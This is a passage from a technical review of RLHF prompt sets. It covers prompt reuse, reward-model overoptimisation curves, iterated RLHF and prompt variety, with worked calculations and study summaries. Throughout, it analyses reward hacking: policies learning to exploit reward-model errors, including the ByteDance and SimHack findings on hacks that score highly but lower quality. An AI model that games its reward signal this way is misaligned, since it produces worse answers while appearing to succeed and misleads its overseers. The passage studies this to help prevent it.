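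Some of these changes may have more to do with answer format than with logic, as in the one-example experiments. Before PPO, Llama scored close to zero on AR-LSAT because it often failed to follow the test's instructions.

### Changing the subject of the prompts

Ivison and colleagues tested a different kind of change, from general prompts to maths prompts. They trained reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback alone or a mix of six preference datasets that included it. They then used each reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter policy on one of three prompt sets: a random sample of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, maths prompts from several sources, or the training questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They tested the policies on other GSM8K questions, where the starting model scored 46%.

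The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with either set of maths prompts than with its own training prompts. Both 70-billion-parameter reward models produced large gains with the GSM8K prompts, and the best policy reached 62%. The researchers conclude that weaker reward models do poorly on prompts unlike their training prompts, whereas stronger ones can use new prompts that match the intended task.

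That seems likely, but the experiment changes several things at once. The maths prompts were new to the UltraFeedback reward models and also covered a different subject, so the smaller model may have failed because it scores maths badly. Holding back some UltraFeedback prompts from reward modelling would have separated the effect of new prompts from the effect of a new subject. The GSM8K prompts also trained the policy on the type of question in the test. The runs with larger reward models used a weaker KL penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05), so size may not account for the whole difference.

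Training on reused prompts also improved maths performance. A policy trained with the larger UltraFeedback reward model on all 60,908 UltraFeedback prompts scored 58% on GSM8K, 12 points above the starting model, although the prompt set was not aimed at that test.

The researchers then tried to improve general performance by adding 20,000 maths and 20,000 coding prompts to the UltraFeedback prompts and sampling the mixture back down to 60,908. The table shows the average across all their benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8.

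| Reward model | GSM8K, reused prompts | GSM8K, mixed prompts | Average, reused prompts | Average, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, six datasets | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, six datasets | 51.5 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

All four averages fell slightly with the mixed prompts, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Chance is a little less likely to be the cause because all four fell, but each figure comes from a single run without error bars. The loss could come from giving other subjects a smaller share of the prompts, which is Ivison and colleagues' explanation, rather than from using new prompts. At most about 40% of the mixed prompts were new to the reward models, because the rest came from UltraFeedback, as did some of the maths and coding prompts.

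In another test, they trained a policy based on Llama 3 8B with the larger UltraFeedback reward model. It averaged 65.8 with reused prompts and 58.9 with mixed ones, the latter below its pre-PPO score of 61.3. The 7-point difference is so unlike the other results that it looks more like a failed run than an effect of the prompts, and repeating the test would have settled the question.

These experiments are more useful for choosing the subject of the prompts than for deciding whether to reuse them. They suggest that a hospital with a small reward model should avoid adding unrelated prompts to its surgical questions, but they don't show whether new surgical questions would be any worse than the ones that trained the reward model.

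### The search for direct evidence of harm

A direct test of whether reuse harms the reward signal would check whether the reward model is less accurate or more overconfident on new answers to its training prompts than on new answers to similar prompts it wasn't trained on. A stronger test would also train one policy on each set of prompts and compare the two with an independent scorer. I couldn't find a published experiment that does all of this for RLHF.

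The closest test of the reward model itself uses arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program can check. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained a reward model on at least ten sampled answers to each training puzzle. The starting model then generated five more answers to each puzzle, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring one. Its choices were nearly as good as those made with the true reward, both on training puzzles and on new puzzles of the same kind. They were much worse on puzzles from a different distribution.

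The reward model did not make poor choices among five sampled answers to the training puzzles, which suggests that memorisation had not badly distorted its scores. It also seems to have gained little from having been trained on those puzzles. But the answers are short, so some of the five may have repeated labelled answers, and choosing among five samples is a much less demanding test than reinforcement learning. When the researchers used the same kind of reward model for PPO, performance soon began to fall, whereas PPO with the true reward kept improving.

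Other work shows that reward models can judge answers to new prompts well enough to be useful. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, then used it to pick answers to prompts from another collection for two further rounds of DPO. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9%. They did not run a comparison on the UltraFeedback prompts, so reusing those might have worked better or worse.

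The evidence that reuse causes harm is weaker than the evidence from the two main experiments, which is itself far from conclusive. Only Li and colleagues compared policies on reused and replaced prompts of the same kind and judged them with a program independent of the reward model. Their result makes severe harm unlikely in that setting, but it doesn't rule out a small loss and is too uncertain to establish a benefit.

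It is also weak evidence about repeated training on a thousand prompts. Both main experiments used one epoch, so the policy had few chances to find whatever the reward model had memorised about each prompt. In the earlier example of a thousand prompts and twenty epochs, the policy gets 320 rollouts per prompt. If 2% of answers mention tram 28, a single rollout will probably miss the extra point, but about six in 320 should earn it, even before training makes such answers more common.

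A better experiment would be fairly easy to run with puzzles. Researchers could generate 2,000 of the same kind, train a reward model on half, and train one policy on each half for twenty epochs, repeating everything with several random seeds. The program could judge every rollout. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) similarly used an answer key to judge 25,600 answers per run, and its reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. Plotting the same gap for the reused and fresh halves would show whether the reward model starts to overrate answers sooner on the prompts it was trained on.

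## How few prompts affect overoptimisation

Researchers usually study overoptimisation by plotting a reward model's score against an independent measure of quality as training goes on. They have done this mostly with large prompt sets. Their curves are a baseline for working out what changes when the policy trains on only a thousand prompts.

### The measured curve

Paying people to judge answers throughout a training run is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used this gold reward model to label pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then used PPO to train a policy against one proxy at a time. The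 proxy's score kept rising during training, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

They found that one formula fitted the gold reward well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constant α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly they fade. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d. It falls back to zero at e times that value of d, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak.

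Illustrative values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 give the following curve, with gold reward in standard deviations.

| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 55 (peak) | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.01 |

The top of this curve is fairly flat, so the result of stopping at half or nearly twice the best divergence is only about 0.04 below the peak. The position of the peak, however, is very sensitive to β. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.12 moves the peak from a divergence of 55 to 20 and lowers its height from 0.74 to 0.54. In the experiments, a single value of α fitted the reinforcement-learning runs for every size of proxy reward model, and β fell as the proxy grew. With a larger proxy, the policy could therefore train for longer before quality began to fall.

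Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several on their data, and they warn that it probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) successfully applies it to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and reports half the error of a quadratic fit.

### Two reward models, one policy

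The test by Bai and colleagues described earlier did not need a gold model. They trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, then trained a policy against only one of them. The two models' scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. In the main version, both reward models had 52 billion parameters, and the policies ranged from 13 million to 52 billion. Other runs paired each policy with a reward model of its own size. The small reward models eventually produced poor policies, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found.

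Answers in this test were limited to 32 tokens, or about 25 words. The best-known fault of reward models is that they score long answers too highly, but the policy had little room to exploit this here, so most of the gap probably came from other errors.

In his lecture, Lambert lists three sources of error in training against a reward model, taken from a 2023 talk by John Schulman. The reward model may be unable to fit people's preferences, it may overfit its training set, or the policy may be trained too hard against it. A gap between two reward models of the same kind is good evidence of overfitting, but comparing them can miss a preference that neither can represent.

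The policy's prompts may also have contributed to the gap. Bai and colleagues say the policy had not seen the data behind the unused reward model, which suggests that the policy's human-written prompts came from the half that trained its own reward model. Half of the project's 137,000 human-written prompts is about 68,000, so 150,000 samples would be roughly two passes through them, or less than one pass if the run also used model-generated prompts. In either case, the two reward models' scores diverged even though the run repeated each prompt few times, if at all.

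A difference in prompts can also look like overoptimisation. Bai and colleagues later compared their reward model's predictions for a new assistant with the choices of crowdworkers who talked to it. The predictions, based on answers to held-out prompts, were much too high. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared.

### Shared and prompt-specific errors

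Reward model scores can be erratic on a single prompt, and follow a smooth curve only when averaged over many questions. Gao and colleagues sampled answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and selected the one that a small proxy reward model scored highest. Among ten answers, this was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. Among a hundred, it was an answer about a tornado (0.90 from the proxy, −0.34 from the gold model), and among 30,000 it was a pothole (0.95 and 0.55).

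The high score for the tornado is a prompt-specific error, since there is no reason to expect tornadoes to score well in answers about cooking. A shared error affects most prompts in the same direction, as when the reward model in Chatain and colleagues' experiment overrated thanks and good wishes. Having few prompts affects the two kinds of error differently.

The following illustration assumes that the policy is deciding, in effect, whether to adopt one habit on every prompt. On prompt i, the reward model overrates the habit by

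$$e_i = s + u_i$$

where s is the shared error and u_i is the prompt-specific error. Assume that the u_i are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Training responds to the average over n prompts, in which s remains whole and the prompt-specific part has a standard deviation of 1/√n. That is about 0.18 for 30 prompts and 0.03 for 1,000.

Now suppose the habit actually lowers quality by 0.1. The table shows how likely the reward model is to favour it on average, if the errors follow a normal distribution.

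| Policy prompts | Typical prompt-specific error in the average | Chance of rewarding the habit, s = 0 | Chance of rewarding the habit, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.18 | 29% | 86% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 16% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |

Over a thousand prompts, the reward model's prompt-specific errors average out, so the bad habit is very unlikely to earn a reward unless the prompts also share an error. A shared error of 0.3 makes a reward almost certain. More prompts of the same kind can't correct a shared error, and the policy may even learn it more reliably from them.

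Training can also reinforce any of many habits, so the habit the reward model overrates most matters more than a typical one. If the errors on a thousand habits are independent, the reward model will by chance overrate one of them by about 0.59 on 30 prompts, or 0.10 on 1,000. Training on 30 prompts is therefore much riskier than the typical error of 0.18 suggests. With 1,000 prompts, a shared error of 0.3 would still be the larger problem.

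*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* proves a formal version of this point for a reward between 0 and 1 and a policy fixed before the prompts are drawn. Without a KL penalty, the average reward on 30 random prompts is within 0.25 of the average over all prompts with 95% confidence. For 1,000 prompts, the margin is 0.04. These margins apply however many rollouts each prompt gets. The reward model's error is a separate term that doesn't shrink with more policy prompts.

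Removing one shared error may not be enough to prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that models with less capacity or a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. But correcting the training objective for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues also explain why averaging out random errors wouldn't remove the peak in the gold reward. Suppose a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, half of any rise in the score comes from true quality and half from noise, so true quality still rises. A fall in true quality must have another cause. They mainly suspect that the policy moves away from the answers on which the reward model was trained. For instance, longer answers might have been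 better throughout the training data, but the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

### How repetition and reuse weaken the averaging

The 1/√n calculation depends on the policy learning the same behaviour on every prompt. After many epochs, the policy may instead learn a different way to exploit the reward model on each prompt, and averaging over prompts then no longer protects against overoptimisation.

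Suppose the reward model's score for each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The most overrated of 16 answers to a prompt then has an expected error of about 1.8. With 320 answers, the number each prompt gets in the earlier example of twenty epochs, the expected error rises to about 2.9. If the policy learned the most overrated answer to every prompt, the reward model would overrate its training answers by about 2.9 on average, whether there were 30 prompts or 1,000. More prompts wouldn't lower this average, because each one adds a positive error of its own.

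This exaggerates the danger. Answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 320 rollouts contain far fewer than 320 independent errors. The policy also has to learn a thousand separate tricks, which takes more training than one habit. On the other hand, reinforcement learning changes the pool of answers it selects from. Once an answer about tram 28 has earned a high score, similar answers become more likely, and the next epoch starts from there.

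Repeating the prompts doesn't average out the reward model's errors either. The reward model stays fixed throughout an ordinary run, so it gives tram 28 the same undeserved point in every epoch. Only new prompts or a new reward model bring new errors to average with the old ones.

Reusing prompts weakens the assumption in another way, because the reward model has already fitted labels for them. Its errors on these prompts may be smaller or larger as a result, and the comparisons in the previous section are too uncertain to show which. If reuse doubled the spread of the prompt-specific errors, the average error for a thousand prompts would rise only from 0.03 to 0.06, as long as the policy still learned general habits. The effect would be much more serious if the policy memorised prompt by prompt, because the 2.9 in the example would become 5.8.

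The errors may not be independent. If the errors on any two prompts have a correlation of 0.05, the average over a thousand prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.23 instead of 0.03, which is no better than averaging over about twenty independent prompts. A thousand questions about the same operation could easily have errors this correlated.

### More epochs or more training?

The two classic studies don't settle whether a policy overoptimises sooner on few prompts, because neither group varied the number of policy prompts. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model and the policy, the amount of comparison data and the KL penalty, while Bai and colleagues varied the sizes of the models.

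Damage from training too long can be mistaken for damage from repeating prompts. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose a run on a thousand prompts follows the illustrative curve and its gain in gold reward peaks at 0.74 after ten epochs. The gain falls to 0.45 after twenty epochs and disappears after about 27. A run on 10,000 prompts reaches the same step counts after one, two and about 2.7 epochs. If the number of prompts made no difference, it would have the same scores at those points.

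To measure the effect of repetition, researchers would have to train one policy on a thousand prompts and another on ten thousand for the same number of steps, then have an independent scorer judge their answers to new prompts. If both policies' scores peaked at the same step, shared errors would be the likely cause of the decline. An earlier peak on a thousand prompts would mean that repetition also did harm.

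Chatain and colleagues saw overoptimisation after a single pass through their prompts, so it doesn't require repetition. Repetition also doesn't always ruin a policy quickly. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training for 15 epochs on 1,000 chat prompts improved the policy's maths. GRPO's collapse on thirty contest questions suggests that memorisation is a risk, but the reward there came from an answer key, not a reward model.

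Bai and colleagues found that more updates per rollout typically made training more stable, but this is little evidence about the effect of repeating prompts, which is different from reusing rollouts.

Prompts also differ in how much they encourage reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that hacking was worse and more frequent where reward scores were higher. The researchers therefore started PPO with low-scoring prompts, because they considered these harder to learn from and less open to hacking. *SimHack* (2026) similarly ranks coding prompts by how strongly hacking learned on them spreads to other prompts, although its rewards come from software tests rather than a reward model. Twenty epochs on a thousand prompts use each prompt twenty times, including any bad ones, so repetition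 should matter more if the set contains prompts whose hacks spread easily.

*Rufus-Air*, a recent recipe, limits how long the policy trains against a learned reward. It puts this stage last, partly to give the policy less time to exploit the reward model, and releases the policy from iteration 29.

### Few prompts for the reward model

A team that uses the same thousand prompts for RLHF and reward model training also has a reward model trained on only a thousand prompts, and there is better evidence about that problem. Gao and colleagues found that, with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance, and optimising against them barely improved the gold reward.

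They then tested whether extra epochs could make up for missing data. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

| Reward-model training | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, 1 epoch | 0.686 |
| The same 2,000 comparisons, 4 epochs | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, 1 epoch | 0.655 |

Training the reward model for four epochs on the same comparisons did not change the gold reward, while training it on four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially. This is clear evidence about repeating data for the reward model, but repeating prompts for the policy is different because the policy writes new answers in each epoch.

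A thousand prompts with one comparison each would fall below the threshold of 2,000 comparisons. Ranking four answers to each prompt gives 6,000 comparisons, though these are less informative than 6,000 unrelated pairs. The threshold may not apply to current reward models, which usually start from much stronger language models. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models needed about as much data as small ones to start improving, which they say conflicted with other internal results.

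Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much adding comparisons helps. They trained reward models on between 2 and 1,000 prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, for a maximum of 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons. Each reward model chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any number of answers.

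That peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise, although a plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model almost as well. It still fitted fairly well when about a third of the labels were flipped. By this formula, going from 100 prompts to 1,000 accounts for a third of the gain between 2 prompts and 1,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 would add slightly less, if the formula still holds there.

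A thousand well-labelled prompts are therefore not obviously too few for a useful reward model, and the returns from adding more diminish steadily. But 300 comparisons per prompt is a great deal of labelling. The numbers of prompts and comparisons also rose together, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of new prompts from that of new answers.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how far to optimise. The useful limit on KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 units. A reward model trained on little data therefore needs only a moderately tighter limit. These numbers don't transfer directly to PPO, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same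 improvement.

### Retraining the reward model

One response to overoptimisation is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. This is iterated RLHF. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict its benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward becomes

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

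At the peak of the illustrative curve, the gain would rise from 0.74 with one round to 1.25 with two, 1.55 with three and 1.76 with four. Each additional round helps less. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances are additive.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between pairs of answers. The researchers trained a small reward model on these choices for five epochs, then ran PPO for 6,000 steps on a separate set of unlabelled instructions. They tested on 2,000 further instructions and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

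In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended below zero. After four rounds, the policies kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence. But most methods improved little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained with every method.

The choice of training data for the reward model mattered most. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a sample of the same size. Averaging several reward models brought no clear advantage when the models were small. Restarting the policy in each round was also safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, because a badly overoptimised policy seldom recovered.

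That last result is a problem for the prediction by Gao and colleagues, which assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped. The prediction also assumes that the policy travels only a fraction of the total distance in each round, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 steps per round, enough to overoptimise before switching to the next reward model. The experiment is therefore not a fair test of the formula, although the gains shrank in both.

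Wolf and colleagues appear to have used the same 1,000 instructions in every round, with new answers. If so, their best reward model had 4,000 comparisons but only 1,000 prompts, and much of the improvement came from judging more answers to the same requests. This is encouraging for a team that can't find more prompts. They also tested a random sample of the comparisons against a sample that included each prompt exactly once, and found only a small difference. But a random quarter of the data would still include about 68% of the prompts, so this was a weak test of whether prompt coverage matters.

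The most likely reason the gains shrink is that better answers are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models about once a week, and the final model ranked 74% of pairs correctly on the earliest data but only 67% on answers from the latest policies. Some of the later labels therefore improved it less than their number suggests.

The AlpacaFarm result doesn't show what happens when the policy also has only a thousand prompts, because its policy trained on a separate set. The models were also tiny by current standards, as the policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Iteration needs labellers in every round, so over four rounds the hospital's surgeons would have to make 4,000 judgements on its thousand surgical questions, and the later answers would be harder to compare.

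## Number and variety of prompts

A reward model's prompt-specific errors average out only over independent prompts, and a set of a thousand prompts may contain far fewer independent ones. For example, a team could reach a thousand by writing 50 questions and having a language model reword each one many times. If a policy does badly on new requests because its prompt set was too small, more prompts of the same kind should help, but if the prompts were too similar, the team needs different ones.

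### A thousand wordings of fifty questions

Suppose one team samples 1,000 different requests from its users, and another samples 50 and writes 20 wordings of each. Both train for twenty epochs and generate 16 answers each time a prompt comes up, as in the earlier example.

| | 1,000 different requests | 20 wordings of 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per request | 20 | 400 |
| Rollouts per request | 320 | 6,400 |
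| Chance that the set includes a skill needed in one request in 200 | 99.3% | 22% |
| Typical prompt-specific error in the average | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The last row again gives the reward model's error on each prompt a standard deviation of 1, and assumes that its errors on two wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.8. If n prompts come in groups of m, with correlation ρ within each group and none between groups, they average out errors only as well as a smaller number of independent prompts:

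$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For the reworded set this is about 62. Assuming no shared error, the chance that the reward model will on average score responses higher for a habit that lowers quality by 0.1 rises from 0.1% to 22%.

Rewording prompts helps somewhat. If the reward model is sensitive to phrasing, its errors on different wordings are less correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the reworded set is equivalent to about 208 independent prompts. Rewording also makes the policy less likely to depend on one exact phrase. But it can't average out an error about the content of a request, and it doesn't add skills that the original prompts lack.

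In theory, too, the benefit of extra prompts depends on coverage. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove an upper bound on generalisation error that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so four times as much data halves the bound. The proof assumes a linear reward model and data that cover the relevant features well enough. Rewording existing prompts increases n but may add little coverage.

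### Measuring variety

Most measures of variety start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings lie close together. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) uses one minus the average cosine similarity between the prompts' embeddings:

$$D = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[\cos(e_i, e_j)\big]$$

This measure would be almost as high for the reworded set as for a set of unrelated prompts. Each prompt has only 19 rewordings among the other 999, so if rewordings have a similarity of 0.9 and unrelated prompts a similarity of 0, D falls only from 1 to 0.98.

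The Vendi score is better at detecting near-duplicates. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure the variety of answers, but it works equally well for prompts. It is the exponential of an entropy,

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by n. A thousand unrelated prompts score 1,000 and a thousand copies of one prompt score 1. The reworded set scores about 90.

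Topic clusters are easier to inspect. An algorithm such as K-means assigns each prompt's embedding to the group with the nearest average, and the team can read a few prompts from each group. But the team chooses the number of groups, so that number isn't evidence of how many topics the prompts cover.

Prompt embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, so they can miss other ways in which a set is uniform. For example, every prompt might be a one-line question, even though real users paste in long documents. Counting the prompts in each format will reveal this. Counting distinct n-grams, another common measure, would be misleading here because rewordings of the same question would look like variety.

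Prompt difficulty has to be measured separately. For maths problems, a team can sample 16 answers to each from a fixed model and count how many are right. With a learned reward, there are no right answers to count, and a low score may mean either that the prompt is hard or that the reward model misjudged a good answer.

Low variety can also be a sign that the prompts match the validation set well. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* found that the 100 training prompts most useful for a validation set were more alike than 100 random ones. The paper warns that this could limit generalisation and suggests choosing prompts with several different validation sets.

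### Comparing sets of the same size

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closest to separating the effect of variety from that of number. It compares training on subsets of equal size, some chosen by K-means and others at random, with checked answers. Lower variety made the policy's entropy fall faster, meaning the policy concentrated its probability on fewer possible answers. Smaller sets also lowered entropy, but 616 problems chosen by clustering gave about the same performance as the full set of about 17,000.

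That agrees with the one-example results, and it means a shortage of prompts is unlikely to explain poor performance on checked problems. But it is weak evidence about rewordings, because even a random subset of 17,000 problems consists mostly of different problems. No published experiment seems to have compared a thousand varied prompts with a thousand rewordings of fifty prompts under a learned reward.

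The evidence that the number of different prompts matters is better for the reward model. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 maths questions, each labelled right or wrong. In one series they used all the questions and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In another they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of them. Both series therefore include a dataset of about 55,000 solutions, one with 5 for each of 11,000 questions and the other with 40 for each of 1,375.

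The reward models then chose among 4 or 64 answers to each problem in MATH500. For a training set of a given size, more questions consistently worked better than more solutions per question, and the gap was wider with 64 answers to choose from. Hou and colleagues call this an effect of prompt diversity, but they changed only the number of questions, all from one collection, so the experiment measures the benefit of more questions rather than greater variety. More solutions per question also helped, which is useful to a team that can't find more prompts.

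In Hou and colleagues' policy experiment, by contrast, performance levelled off early in training on more than 200,000 prompts. Each round used 1,024 prompts and eight updates, so a thousand prompts would not have filled even the first round. They tracked performance during training instead of comparing prompt sets of different sizes, so later measurements reflect more updates as well as more prompts. Performance may have levelled off simply because the policy had little more to learn from the reward model, and they suspect that the reward model's inaccuracies contributed.

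Their advice to use a moderate number of prompts applies only to the policy. For the reward model, they recommend collecting as many varied prompts as possible. A team that uses the same thousand prompts for both is therefore more likely to have too few for the reward model than for the policy.

### ByteDance's five million new prompts

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the largest test of adding policy prompts. The ByteDance researchers had a million prompts covering mathematics, coding, creative writing and other tasks, and collected five million more, mostly from open sources. Training a model with about 25 billion parameters on the combined set gave an overall test score of 37.7, the same as training on the original million. With the combined set, the score peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

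The researchers examined the rewards to find the cause. A generative reward model compared each answer with a reference and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For other tasks, it was the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, as chosen by an ordinary reward model. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read them, they found that many of the high-scoring ones exploited the reward model and were worse than the references.

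They then selected prompts in four steps, a method they call Pre-PPO:

1. They trained a first policy on the combined set.
2. The generative reward model scored the smaller model's answers to the new prompts.
3. They normalised the scores within each domain, because typical scores differ between, say, mathematics and creative writing.
4. They kept the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, or about 500,000, added them to the original million and trained again.

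They also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts, then adding mathematics and finally everything else. The table shows the effect of both changes together. The larger model has about 150 billion parameters.

| Model and test | Original million | Selected prompts and new order |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, first test set | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| Smaller model, harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 |
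| Larger model, first test set | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Larger model, harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Larger model, human judges | 64.4 | 67.6 |

On the harder test set, selection alone raised the larger model's score to 35.1, which is most of that gain. The improvements are small but consistent, and the human judges' overall preference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse.

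The result shows that adding prompts can fail when many of them make the reward easy to exploit. It is weak evidence about whether a thousand prompts are enough. The runs lasted up to about 4,000 steps, so unless each step used more than 250 prompts, the policy never finished one pass through the original million. In that case, the extra prompts didn't reduce repetition, because no prompts were being repeated. They also came largely from fields that the first million already covered, so they increased the number of prompts more than their variety.

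How long training kept improving test scores depended on the kind of prompt. Scores on tasks checked by a program improved throughout. Scores on tasks with a correct reference answer improved until about step 2,800, and scores on tasks with a reference chosen by the reward model improved only until about step 2,100. A set of only creative-writing prompts would fall entirely into the last group, while a mixed set would include some tasks with more reliable rewards.

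Choosing prompts with low scores is also a rough method. The researchers found that it had removed some useful math and logic prompts, whose answers differed only in small details. Restoring those prompts slightly improved overall performance.

### New inputs and narrower answers

Before 2023, most studies of RLHF tested models on the same kinds of input used in training. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested how well the training carried over to other kinds of input. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then had it summarise news articles. They also tested AlpacaFarm's instruction-following models on a broader collection of requests and on instructions with several linked steps. GPT-4 judged the answers.

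RLHF gave better answers than supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It is less clear whether it generalised better, because moving from Reddit to news lowered the two methods' scores by about the same amount, and RLHF held up much better only on the multi-step instructions. The reward model for summaries was right on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons.

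Every prompt in the Reddit experiment asked for a summary of a Reddit post. Some of what the policy learned from this uniform prompt set carried over to news, presumably because summarising takes much the same skill in both. But the dataset had about 120,000 posts, so the content of the prompts varied.

RLHF also narrowed the range of answers. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured variety in wording and, using embeddings, in meaning. On both measures, RLHF produced much less varied summaries of the same post. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though by much less. A measure based on whether sentences contradicted or implied each other showed no meaningful difference. A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further.

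Less varied answers make repeated prompts less useful and may also hurt generalisation. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) compares a model trained on the more varied GRPO rollouts with one trained on the less varied ones, both with checked answers. The model trained on the more varied rollouts scored 1.8 points higher on familiar kinds of test and 2.6 points higher on unfamiliar ones.

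Later work broadly confirms the narrowing. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) cites studies that found it in vocabulary, grammar, meaning and concepts. It can be partly avoided. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding a reward for novelty increased average output diversity by 18% and 14% over PPO for two small Llama models on the same Reddit task.

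However, more varied wording doesn't guarantee more varied ideas. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counts the different approaches that models take to maths problems. Every reinforcement-learning method tested, including those designed to preserve variety, reduced that number below the base model's, and the number kept falling as training continued. The models were rewarded based on checked answers, so the narrowing isn't limited to training with learned rewards.

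### Prompts that don't match the target

A varied set of prompts can still be the wrong one. In *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on large collections of maths problems and tested them on six benchmarks that differed from the training data in topic and difficulty. A program checked the answers.

Their method learns how often to draw each training prompt. It sets aside 10% of each benchmark as a sample of the target task, then estimates whether learning from a given training prompt also improves accuracy on that sample. The probability q of drawing prompt i changes according to

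$$q_{t+1,i} \propto q_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta\, \hat g_{t,i}}$$

where η sets the speed of adjustment. The estimate ĝ is negative for prompts that help on the target, so training draws them more often. A penalty raises ĝ for prompts whose answers keep getting identical rewards, since GRPO learns nothing from those.

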